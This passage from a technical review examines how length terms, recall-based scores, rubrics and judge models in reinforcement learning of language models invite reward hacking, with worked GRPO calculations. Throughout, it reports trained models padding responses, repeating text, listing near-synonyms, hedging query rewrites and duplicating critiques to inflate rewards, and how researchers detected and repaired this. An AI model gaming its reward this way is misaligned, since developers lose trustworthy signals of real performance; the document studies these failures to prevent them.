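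The length limit makes this worse. The reward keeps rising until the limit, and a response that reaches it has no room left for an answer. Response lengths vary between samples, so a model whose average length is close to the limit will often exceed it. If the training code counts an unfinished response as wrong, that response scores 1 − 1 = 0, the best score a wrong response can get. The model then maximizes its reward on questions it can't solve by filling all the available space. This would explain why the share of finished responses fell.

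The keyword reward has both problems to a lesser degree. It stops increasing after 20 keywords, and a model can earn the full bonus well within the limit. It is still a poor measure of checking, because a model gets the same reward for writing "but" twenty times as for having twenty real second thoughts. Chen and colleagues found that the reward did not hurt accuracy, but did not find that it helped.

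### The cosine reward

Yeo and colleagues began with the opposite problem, because their models' responses grew too long even without a reward for length. They took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both already trained to imitate long solutions, and applied PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Responses grew until they reached the 16,000-token window, and accuracy fell because many never got to an answer. The share of responses that overran eventually levelled off, presumably because overrunning earned no reward, but accuracy had already fallen by then.

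Their cosine reward makes the value of length depend on whether the answer is right. Short responses earn more when correct, and long responses lose less when wrong. For a response of L tokens that finishes within the limit L<sub>max</sub>, the reward is

$$R = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here r<sub>0</sub> is the reward at zero length and r<sub>L</sub> the value it approaches at the limit. Correct and wrong responses have separate pairs of values. In one of the paper's settings, the reward for a correct response falls from 2 to 1 as length increases, and the reward for a wrong one rises from −10 to 0. A response that hits the limit gets −10. With that experiment's limit of 14,336 tokens, the rewards are:

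| Response length | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens (a quarter of the limit) | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens (half) | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens (three quarters) | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 tokens (the limit) | −10 | −10 |

The reward is meant to make a model brief when it can answer correctly and keep it working when it can't. The last row also closes the loophole in the STILL length reward, because a response that reaches the length limit gets the lowest possible score.

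These settings still strongly favour longer responses. Lengthening a response from a quarter of the limit to three quarters lowers its reward by 0.71 if it is correct and raises it by 7.07 if it is wrong. If the extra text doesn't change the probability p that the answer is right, the shorter response earns more on average only when 0.71p is greater than 7.07(1 − p), which requires p to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The same threshold applies to any two lengths below the limit, because the wrong-answer reward always changes ten times as much as the correct-answer reward. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right therefore gains from padding its response, as long as it stays within the limit. Yeo and colleagues describe the effect as trained risk aversion, and found that chains got longer as they lowered the reward for correct answers relative to that for wrong ones.

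In the main comparison, on the Llama model, the cosine reward kept length and training accuracy much steadier than the plain reward did, and scores on the test benchmarks improved. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed with the plain reward, while the cosine reward with a repetition penalty raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 47.3 to 49.7 per cent. Developers have since used the cosine reward in a medical model.

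It matters a great deal whether the reward for correct answers favors shorter or longer responses. When Yeo and colleagues reversed theirs to favor longer ones, with 0 for a correct response at zero length and up to 10 near the limit, length grew explosively and the model became less able to finish within its context window. The STILL length reward also gave longer correct responses more and also failed, so the two results support each other.

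A larger context window did not always improve results either. With the same number of training samples, a window of 8,000 tokens performed better than windows of 4,000 and 16,000. Yeo and colleagues think a model needs more training before it can make use of a larger window.

### Repetition on hard questions

After enough training with the cosine reward, the model began to lengthen its chains on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They saw the strongest pressure towards length, and the most repetition, when training accuracy was low. The 91 per cent threshold explains this, because nearly every response to a hard question is below it, and repeating a paragraph is an easy way to reduce the penalty.

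Their remedy was a repetition penalty. The code scans each response for runs of N tokens that have already appeared in it and gives every token in a repeated run a small negative reward. In the setting described above, N was 40 and the penalty was 0.05 per token. With the penalty, the model scored better on the benchmarks and wrote shorter chains. The check detects only exact copies, so a model could still pad its chains by rephrasing itself.

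The penalty worked best when it was applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response. PPO makes this possible because it can assign rewards to individual tokens. In the form of GRPO described earlier, every token in a response shares one advantage, so a penalty for one repeated paragraph would also discourage the sound reasoning around it.

Yeo and colleagues narrowed the penalty's reach further with a discount factor, which shrinks a reward slightly for each token between it and the earlier token being credited. At 0.999, a penalty keeps about 37 per cent of its strength 1,000 tokens earlier. Accuracy on the 500 competition-style questions was 50.4 per cent before reinforcement learning, 55.7 per cent after training with an undiscounted penalty, and 58.0 per cent with a factor of 0.999. Discounting the correctness reward as well, with a factor of 0.99 on both, lowered accuracy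 to 47.9 per cent, and the model tended to abandon an approach that did not produce an answer quickly. A correct answer at the end of a long chain gave almost no credit to the early steps that led to it.

### Paying only up to a target

Wang, Yan and colleagues built a more cautious length reward. They first record how long the untrained model's response to each question is, and add a fixed number of tokens to get a target. Correct responses receive no length reward or penalty. A wrong response loses a little reward for each token by which it misses the target, and gains nothing by going past it:

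$$R^{\text{length}} = -\eta\,\max(0,\ L_{\text{target}} - L) \quad \text{if the answer is wrong}$$

With η set to 0.3/9,000, a wrong response that is 3,000 tokens short loses 0.1 points, compared with the 1 point a correct answer earns. A second penalty applies when ten-token sequences recur more than ten times in a response.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, with training responses capped at 8,192 tokens. Accuracy, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and over three tests of general science and knowledge, was as follows (in per cent):

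| Training method | Mathematics, without the length reward | Mathematics, with it | General, without it | General, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6 | 46.9 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 49.9 | 52.6 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| GSPO | 49.4 | 53.8 | 66.1 | 67.6 |

This is good evidence that a length reward can help, and it counts against Chen and colleagues' general conclusion. Wang, Yan and colleagues also found gains of two to three points in mathematics on two other small models. When they continued training the GSPO version with a cap of 12,000 tokens, its mathematics average rose from 53.8 to 56.3 per cent. But adding the reward to ordinary GRPO lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 18.7 to 16.4 per cent. Raising GRPO's upper clipping limit improved the mathematics average by more than six points, about twice as much as the length reward did.

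Even this modest reward led to some padding. Without the repetition penalty, accuracy still improved, but the proportion of distinct sequences in the responses fell. Directly rewarding the number of distinct sequences did not solve the problem, because the model learned to exploit that measure too. A judge model counted more backtracking after training with the full reward (121 instances against 103), but longer responses have more room for backtracking.

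The three differences from the STILL length reward are that correct responses get no reward for length, the incentive ends at a target, and the amounts are small. All three reduce the reward a model can get by padding its responses. The studies used different training set-ups, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters most.

### Paying in steps for chart reading

Length rewards can also cause problems when the target is only a few hundred tokens. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, used GRPO to train small models to answer questions about charts. They wanted each response to identify the chart type, reconstruct the underlying data table and set out the steps of the calculation, so that a person could check them. A response earned rewards for these parts and for the right answer, plus one point for having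 between 150 and 400 tokens.

Early in training, some models reached the required length by adding newline characters or repeating the same step, especially smaller models that did not reliably write out their reasoning. The filler earned the full length reward, and if nobody intervened, training could collapse and never recover.

Sinha and colleagues therefore gave half a point to responses of at least 100 tokens and a full point only to those above 150. More than five newlines in a row reduced a response's length reward to zero. *Chart-RVR* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, already describes this scheme. A model that writes very short responses can reach the lower threshold more easily, so training can lengthen them gradually. With a single threshold, the first responses to cross it may be full of filler, which training would then reinforce. However, the newline rule blocks only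 one kind of filler and doesn't penalize repeated reasoning steps.

No run isolates the length reward, so the experiments don't show whether it improved chart reading. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with only the accuracy, format and length rewards raised its accuracy from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent on EvoChart, a set of irregular real-world charts, but lowered it from 69.2 to 58.6 per cent on ChartFC, a set of yes-or-no questions. The baseline in both cases was the untrained model prompted to use the same layout. Adding rewards for the chart type and data table raised the EvoChart score to 51.7 per cent.

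The moderation study at Meta comes closer to isolating the effect of a length reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues added a reward for explanations whose length fell within a target range and measured F1, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and stayed at 0.49 for Qwen3-8B, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals. Adding a reward based on a judge model's score for reasoning quality brought F1 to 0.60 and 0.61, respectively. The content of the explanations seems to have mattered more than their length.

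### Paying for three lines of thinking

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) report the most favourable result for a very simple reward. They had a language model write 50 reward functions and tested each one in a short GRPO run that trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Every run also included three fixed rewards, two for format and one for the correct answer.

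The best of the 50 counted the non-empty lines in the model's thinking. It gave 1 point for one line, 2 for two and 3 for three or more, and subtracted a point if the thinking section was missing. Accuracy on the 1,319 test questions was 64.9 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent for the three fixed rewards alone. The F1 scores were 0.787 and 0.609.

Because this reward looks easy to exploit, Ahmadi and colleagues checked what the trained model wrote. Its thinking averaged 6.13 lines, about twice the number needed for the full reward. Correct responses averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51, and 63 per cent of the lines in correct responses contained arithmetic, compared with 51 per cent in wrong ones. They argue that if the model had been adding empty text to collect the reward, correct and wrong responses should have looked alike, or the wrong ones should have been longer.

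The audit makes simple line padding unlikely, though Ahmadi and colleagues accept that it can't rule out subtler tricks. A more basic reason to expect little padding is that it could add little reward, since the reward stops at three lines and a grade-school problem usually needs about that much working anyway. Comparing the model's line counts with those of the model trained without this reward would have shown how much the reward changed them.

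The 21-point gain probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. Ahmadi and colleagues chose the reward by its score on the test questions, which favours lucky runs. They also counted an answer as wrong if it was outside the required tags. Accepting answers found anywhere in the response added 2.0 points to this model's score, but 9.2 points to the score of another model trained with three of the discovered rewards. They don't report how much this would add to the baseline's score, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

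Another of the 50 rewards shows that the choice of length limits can strongly affect accuracy. It gave 3 points for thinking of between 100 and 400 characters and deducted 1 point for anything else. Accuracy fell to 9.4 per cent, far below the baseline. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the drop to the upper limit, which penalised the model whenever a problem needed more than a few lines of working and trained it to stop before completing the derivation.

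## Task scores and judge models that reward extra words indirectly

A reward with no length term can still encourage longer responses if extra text might earn credit and carries little or no penalty when it is wrong. The simplest case is a reward based on recall, the share of the correct items that a response includes. Its counterpart is precision, the share of the response's items that are correct.

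Suppose annotators have given a video clip three emotion labels: angry, hurt and worried. One response lists three labels and gets two right. Another lists ten and includes all three correct ones. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranks them differently from recall:

| Response | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels, 2 correct | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 labels, 3 correct | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

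If a response lists n labels, c of them correct, and the clip has m correct labels in all, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

Adding a guess with probability p of being right changes the expected F1 to 2(c + p)/(n + m + 1). This is higher than the current F1 only if p exceeds c/(n + m), which is half the current F1. The first response above should therefore add a fourth label only if its chance of being right is better than one in three. Under recall, adding a label raises the expected score if it has any chance of being right.

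In a chemistry experiment in *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model rewarded only for recall of the correct tool calls made about 18 calls per question, roughly six times as many as it needed. Recall was 98 per cent and precision 20 per cent. Half the calls were duplicates, which can't raise recall, but the reward did not penalise them. Adding precision to the reward cut calls to about three per question and raised F1 for choosing the right tools from 33 to 95 per cent.

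### Near-synonyms in emotion recognition

F1 works only if the scorer counts wrong and redundant items properly. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with groups of four to train a model that names the emotions of a person in a video. The model may use any words, so the scorer has to match words that mean the same thing. It reduces each word to its base form, merges synonyms, and then maps specific emotions to broader ones using five "emotion wheels", charts that group related emotions. The reward is the F1 score on the merged groups, averaged over the five wheels.

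The model learned to list many emotion words, which raised its score because similar labels were merged. Suppose the ten labels in the example were angry, annoyed, irritated, furious, hurt, sad, upset, worried, anxious and surprised. An emotion wheel might merge them into anger, sadness, fear and surprise. Three of the four groups are correct, so precision is 0.75 instead of 0.30, and F1 rises from 0.46 to 0.86. Adding a synonym of an earlier guess doesn't lower the score, and a loosely related word might match a group the model had missed.

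Lian and colleagues couldn't detect this problem from the reward, because the long lists scored high. They noticed it in the outputs, which were slow to generate and hard to read. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025), an earlier paper on the same task, had described the same exploit.

The repair multiplies the score by a penalty when the response has more words than there are correct labels. The penalty counts the words before merging, so synonyms are no longer free. Lian and colleagues tried three versions:

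$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

The table applies them to the ten-word list above, and gives the scores that Lian and colleagues measured on 532 test clips:

| Penalty | Multiplier for the ten-word list | Reward for the list | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.86 | 68.39 |
| P<sub>1</sub> | 0.13 | 0.11 | 67.60 |
| P<sub>2</sub> | 0.30 | 0.26 | 67.79 |
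| P<sub>3</sub> | 0.48 | 0.41 | 68.05 |

All three penalties give the ten-word list a lower reward than the three-word response, which earns 0.67, and all three stopped the overlong outputs. Lian and colleagues recommend P<sub>2</sub> or P<sub>3</sub> because the reward deteriorated during training with P<sub>1</sub>. With P<sub>3</sub>, however, any response of two or more words earns nothing when a clip has only one correct label, because log m is zero.

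An earlier model, AffectGPT, scored 62.84 when Lian and colleagues trained it on the same data without reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement therefore remained with the penalties in place, so padding evidently accounted for little of it. But the test used the same merged F1 as the reward, so it doesn't show whether people would find the shorter lists more accurate. The model trained with reinforcement learning also did slightly worse than its predecessor on tests that only involve classifying a speaker's sentiment as positive or negative, partly because it still over-labelled, producing more nuanced emotion words than the task needed.

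The extra length was in the answers themselves, since Lian and colleagues had dropped the reasoning chain from their final model after finding that it scored better without one.

### Hedging in video search

Video search has no list of correct answers to compare with. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model at TikTok that rewrites a user's search query based on the last video they watched. Someone who searches for "jaguar" after watching a video about cars probably doesn't want wildlife clips.

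The reward comes from the relevance model that the search engine already uses to rank videos. It scores each rewrite against videos that users tended to click (S<sub>pos</sub>), videos they tended to ignore (S<sub>neg</sub>) and five random ones (S<sub>rand</sub>). Apart from upper and lower limits, the reward was

$$r_{\text{base}} = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

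Wen and colleagues considered GRPO impractical at their scale. Their method samples 30 rewrites of each query and usually trains the model to prefer the two with the highest reward over the two with the lowest. As in GRPO, any feature of the rewrites that raises the reward becomes more common.

In a pilot deployment, the model learned to append clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to texts that share words with a video, and the clicked videos usually covered more intents than the ignored ones, so the extra words raised S<sub>pos</sub> more than S<sub>neg</sub>. A recall score creates a similar incentive, because each added intent is another chance of a match.

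A length limit hid part of the problem. The search engine uses at most 30 tokens of a rewrite, so the relevance model scored only those. The reward did not penalize a rewrite for being unfinished at the limit, so it could not distinguish a model that finished its rewrites from one that rarely did.

Wen and colleagues found the problem because they also tracked measures outside the reward. Average length rose gradually week after week, and the share of rewrites that hit the limit rose sharply, while all the reward-based measures were still improving.

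They added two small penalties:

$$r = r_{\text{base}}\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05}\cdot 0.98^{\,\text{cut}}$$

L is the length in tokens, and "cut" is 1 if the rewrite hit the limit and 0 otherwise. A rewrite that hits the limit keeps 0.991 × 0.98 = 97.1 per cent of its reward. Because the method selects rewrites by rank, even a 3 per cent loss can decide which of several similar candidates the model learns from.

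To test the repair, Wen and colleagues trained the model twice on the same week of data and evaluated both versions on the following week:

| Measure | Without the penalties | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites hitting the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| S<sub>pos</sub> | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The rise in reward is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reward in the table includes the penalties. Hitting the limit less often would by itself raise the reward by about 1.3 per cent, which is roughly the whole increase. The 5 per cent rise in S<sub>pos</sub> is more convincing because S<sub>pos</sub> contains no penalty. The shorter rewrites matched the clicked videos better, so the hedging was not needed for relevance. However, more than a third of rewrites still hit the limit.

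The company required each weekly update to pass checks on length and the share of cut-off rewrites. Over five months, these and two checks on the text's predictability blocked 3 of 20 updates that a check on reward alone would have let through.

### Too many critiques, then the same one repeated

The third case concerns judge models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Alibaba on training models to read two responses to a prompt, write a critique and choose the better one. Rewarding only the final choice is risky, because a model that guesses will be right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong commercial model, wrote flawed critiques in 26 per cent of the cases where it chose correctly.

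The team therefore wanted to reward critiques for making the same points as human ones, with another language model measuring the overlap. They first tested several overlap scores on 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or unsound. When Gemini 2.5 Pro measured the overlap and counted every point in the critiques, recall agreed with their labels in 46 cases and F1 in 42, so recall looked like the better measure.

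The recall score failed as a reward. The model learned to write too many critiques, since any of them might match a human one. The reward rose during training while benchmark performance fell, a direct example of Goodhart's law. The 49 test critiques did not reveal this problem because they came from models that had not trained on the recall score.

The team switched to F1 and counted only the main arguments. A critique earned a bonus if its F1 was above 0.5 and the model also chose the right response. For training examples without a human critique, the team trained a second model to predict the bonus.

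Late in a longer training run, the model began exploiting the reward in a new way, by repeating identical critiques, and its responses became far too long. This time the warning sign was that the reward for critiques rose unreasonably while the reward for choosing the right response fell. F1 should penalise repetition as long as the scorer detects it. But if the scorer counts each copy as a separate match, the model can raise the precision of a critique with one good point and one bad point from 1/2 to 9/10 by making the good point nine times. To fix this, the team instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments before measuring the overlap.

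On all seven benchmarks, the finished 7-billion-parameter model did better than a version trained without the critique bonus. The paper gives averages of 64.8 and 61.6 per cent, but the seven scores behind the first figure average 63.4, so the gain is about two points, not three. Wang, Wang and colleagues then used both models as scorers to train a third model with GRPO. The scorer trained with the critique bonus led to shorter responses, which other judge models preferred by 52 to 39 per cent, with the rest ties. These results support the method as a whole, but no experiment tests the check for repetition separately.

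### Checklists

A rubric is a checklist that a judge model applies to an open-ended answer. If most of its items give credit for mentioning something, it works like a recall score, and a longer answer will usually satisfy more items. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length was essentially unrelated to whether answers satisfied the items that required something to be absent. The paper acknowledges that this is a correlation, but we would expect this pattern if the items requiring something to be present were causing the growth.

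Shortening answers does not necessarily make them better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that rubric training in medicine and science raised scores while making answers less appropriate. One variant's answers were 42 per cent shorter but no more appropriate, which suggests that the underlying fault was adding up points for separate items, and that length was only one way to collect those points. Not all rubrics lengthen answers. With the rubrics in *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers to health questions averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model.

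### Scorers that learned to prefer length

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and people often choose the longer one, as OpenAI's trainers did for early ChatGPT. Length is also much easier for a model to detect than accuracy or relevance. In their experiments, Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between score and length.

They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On web questions, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the learned reward (58 per cent). When they instead balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than chance, so much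 of what it had learned was evidently length.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the reward model two outputs, trained one to follow length and the other to be independent of it, and discarded the length output before reinforcement learning. At a given length, the resulting models scored better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a tuned length penalty. The preference for length persists in newer judges, however. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30 per cent longer than those of models trained partly on fixed rules.

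Scorers that grade a reasoning chain step by step have the same bias, according to the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues. They also warn of "stalling tokens", which are repeated thoughts and pointless self-corrections that look like careful reasoning and keep the score high, but they give no figures for how common these are. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the bias towards long steps directly in *CoLD*. They had a language model reword the steps of mathematical solutions at greater length without changing their logic, and the scorer consistently rated the longer versions higher than the originals.

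Their correction subtracts a length penalty and a second model's estimate of how much of the score is due to wordiness. They tested it by having the scorer pick the best of 16 solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Average accuracy on two sets of mathematics questions rose from 57.9 to 61.5 per cent, and the chosen solutions shrank from 440 to 258 tokens. With the length penalty alone, accuracy was 58.2 per cent and the solutions were 398 tokens long. With solutions from two weaker models, the full correction raised accuracy by only about one point. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues used a corrected scorer as the reward in GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting model was more accurate and wrote less than the one trained with the uncorrected scorer.

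## Why a small length term can dominate the GRPO update

Developers who add a length term to a correctness reward usually give it a small coefficient, so that it separates responses of similar quality without outweighing correctness. Under GRPO, a small coefficient often doesn't limit the length term's influence, because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When every response in a group is equally right or wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, so the division largely cancels the coefficient.

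### Groups where every answer is wrong, or every answer is right

Suppose a model writes four responses to a hard question, with lengths of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and all four are wrong. Each earns −1 for the wrong answer plus c × length/8,000, where c is the coefficient. (With c = 1, this is the STILL length reward with a limit of 8,000 tokens.) The average reward is −1 + 0.625c and the standard deviation is 0.28c, which gives:

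| Length | Reward | Reward minus average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −1 + 0.25c | −0.375c | −1.34 |
| 4,000 | −1 + 0.5c | −0.125c | −0.45 |
| 6,000 | −1 + 0.75c | +0.125c | +0.45 |
| 8,000 | −1 + c | +0.375c | +1.34 |

The coefficient c cancels in the last column, so the longest wrong response gets +1.34 whether c is 1 or 0.001. A correct response in an evenly split group gets about +1. GRPO can therefore reinforce the longest wrong response to this question more strongly than a correct response to another question.

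The cancellation occurs because standardised scores stay the same when we multiply every raw score by the same positive number or add the same number to each, as *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same result for a method that rewards agreement with the group's majority answer, and identifies an exception. Training code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the coefficient matters again once the standard deviation is about as small as that constant. If the constant is 0.0001, c has to fall to about 0.0004 before the advantages in the table halve.

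With a length penalty, the signs flip. The 2,000-token response gets an advantage of +1.34, and the model learns to stop sooner on questions it can't solve. When every response is correct, a penalty at least favours the shorter ones, as the developer intended, but the size of the advantage depends little on how much shorter they are. If seven correct responses have 2,000 tokens and an eighth has 2,001, the eighth gets −2.65, the same as a wrong response among seven correct ones.

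Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are those in the third column, which shrink as c does. At c = 0.01, the longest wrong response gets only +0.004. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that dropping the division gave faster improvement and higher peak rewards on open-ended tasks, where scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 would otherwise count as much as 0, 0.5 and 1. But parts of the reward with a narrow range may then have too little influence. This may be why the model in *GDPO*'s tool-calling test never learned the format without the division, since format was worth between 0 and 1 and correctness between −3 and 3. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling* suggests, as a compromise, clipping the standard deviation so that the divisor can't become too small. With a floor of 0.1 and c = 0.01, the longest wrong response would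 get +0.04.

Small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers. If the model solves a question one time in five, all four responses in a group of four are wrong 41 per cent of the time, and all 16 in a group of 16 are wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. For a question it never solves, every group is all wrong. These groups have no weight in the update when the reward depends only on correctness, but adding a length term gives them full weight. The length reward in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* took only about 0.1 points from wrong responses that fell short of a target. In an all-wrong group, however, that deduction counts as much as a correct answer does elsewhere, until every response reaches the target.

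In *EFRame*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn that any auxiliary reward, including one for format or for the randomness of the model's choices, can cause a similar problem. Wrong responses can gain from being shorter and correct ones can lose from being longer, which leads to reward hacking. They therefore use a plain right-or-wrong reward whenever possible. If the first five responses to a question are all wrong, their method samples 20 more with greater randomness and trains only on the correct ones. On a set of geometry problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.2 per cent accuracy with the full method and 50.8 per cent with GRPO. The GRPO baseline also used a right-or-wrong reward, so the comparison supports the extra sampling and related changes but doesn't measure the harm from auxiliary rewards.

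### Long correct responses that score below average

A length term can also discourage a correct response in a mixed group. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 − 0.5 × length/8,000. Three correct responses have 2,000, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and a fourth response is wrong. The rewards are 0.875, 0.875, 0.5 and 0, averaging 0.5625. The long correct response is below average, so its advantage is −0.17 and training makes it less likely. Without dividing by the standard deviation, its advantage is −0.06, which is closer to zero but still negative.

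Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, derive the general formula. If n of the G responses are correct, their average length is L̄ and each token costs γ, the reward of correct response i minus the group average can be written as

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)(1-\gamma\bar{L})-\gamma(L_i-\bar{L})$$

The first term is the credit for being correct, which shrinks as more of the group is correct. The second is the penalty for being longer than the average correct response. In the example, the two terms are 0.1875 and 0.25.

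Peng and colleagues say that wrong responses "dilute" the length baseline, because the group average sets the baseline for a correct response at (n/G)L̄ instead of L̄. In the formula above, this lowers the credit of every correct response in the group equally, so long ones have less credit to offset their length.

In the example, lowering the coefficient from 0.5 to below 0.4 keeps the long response's advantage positive. But if the wrong response were also correct, the credit term would be zero, and any response of above-average length would get a negative advantage, however small the coefficient.

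### Paying the length term only to correct responses

The simplest repair is to give wrong responses no length term. They then all earn the same reward, and an all-wrong group drops out of training as it does under plain GRPO. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, use this length reward for mathematics:

$$r^{\text{len}}_i = \delta+\alpha(1-\delta)\,\frac{L_{\text{longest}}-L_i}{L_{\text{longest}}-L_{\text{shortest}}} \quad \text{if correct, and 0 if wrong}$$

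The longest and shortest lengths are those of the correct responses in the group, δ is a minimum reward, and α sets how fast the reward falls with length. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, accuracy on olympiad problems rose by 4.6 per cent and responses shrank by 46.3 per cent. These changes can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the method also cuts reasoning chains short during training, prompts the model to answer immediately, and trains on the results. Work on medical questions has also used a correctness-weighted length reward.

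Giving the length reward only to correct responses does not solve the problem in groups where every response is correct. Han and colleagues' formula makes it worse, because two correct responses that differ in length by one token get the highest and lowest length rewards before GRPO standardises the rewards.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this damage from a test of an earlier penalty, which applies only to correct responses and measures how many standard deviations each one is above or below its group's average length. After 800 training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 imitator scored 87.2 per cent on 500 competition-style questions with plain GRPO, 60.5 per cent with a penalty coefficient of 0.2, and 76.0 per cent even with a coefficient of 0.01. Asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees, one of the penalised models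 wrote a single line of working and got the answer wrong. Accuracy on the much harder AIME 2024 was about 41 per cent in all three cases. The model's responses to an easy question have similar lengths, so small differences in length produced large differences in reward, and the model learned to shorten those responses too much.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, set out to test whether length terms on wrong responses cause training to collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with groups of 16 and this reward, plus a format reward:

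$$r = c+0.3\,c\left(1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right)-\beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is the weight of length on wrong responses. The untrained model scored 88.8 per cent on the 500 competition-style questions, with an average of 5,553 tokens. After 1,200 steps the results were:

| β | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
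| 0, one run | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 59.6 | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8 | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8 | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2 | 1,453 |

A tenfold change in β made little difference to the final accuracy, as expected from the cancellation. But these runs are weak evidence that the term on wrong responses caused the collapse. One of the two runs without it also collapsed, and if half of all such runs collapse anyway, three runs would all collapse one time in eight. The formula subtracts more from short wrong responses than from long ones, although Lee and colleagues describe it as a penalty on length, so it's unclear whether the term favored short or long wrong responses.

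A simpler design, which subtracted 0.3 × L/L<sub>max</sub> from the reward for every response, right or wrong, gives clearer evidence. Accuracy fell to 68.0 per cent and length to 561 tokens. Across the study, all eight methods that applied a continuous length term to wrong responses collapsed, compared with one of the six that did not. Li and colleagues also saw training collapse with a reward that penalised long wrong responses.

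The trouble with an all-wrong group is that its advantages stay just as large when the differences in length become trivial. Lee and colleagues explain the collapse partly by "explosive" advantages, which they say grow without limit as the lengths become similar. But no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or 3.87, and their own calculation for a group of two gives advantages of exactly +1 and −1 whenever the lengths differ.

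They also found that penalties with a fixed threshold were stable, which they attribute to the lack of a continuous gradient. A more direct explanation is that the penalty stops affecting the update once every response is under the threshold. Until then, if only one response in a group is over the threshold and the rewards are otherwise equal, that response gets the full advantage of −3.87.

### Normalising correctness and length separately

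*GDPO*, from researchers at Nvidia, standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r^{\text{correct}}_i-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}+w_2\,\frac{r^{\text{length}}_i-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. The paper's main argument for separate normalisation is that ordinary GRPO loses information. If two responses can each earn up to two points, ordinary GRPO gives them the same advantages whether their rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. With separate normalisation, the better response's advantage is twice as large in the second case as in the first.

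Applying the weights after the standardisation helps with length, because a smaller weight now reduces its effect. In the all-wrong group at the start, the longest response would get 1.34w<sub>2</sub>. Length still decides the order of the responses, however, and the size of the differences in length still doesn't matter. *CONCUR* (2026) describes a group of eight correct responses in which one has a slightly lower auxiliary score. With equal weights and a slightly different standard deviation formula, that response gets −2.47 however small the gap. In a group where half the responses are wrong, the wrong ones get only −1.87.

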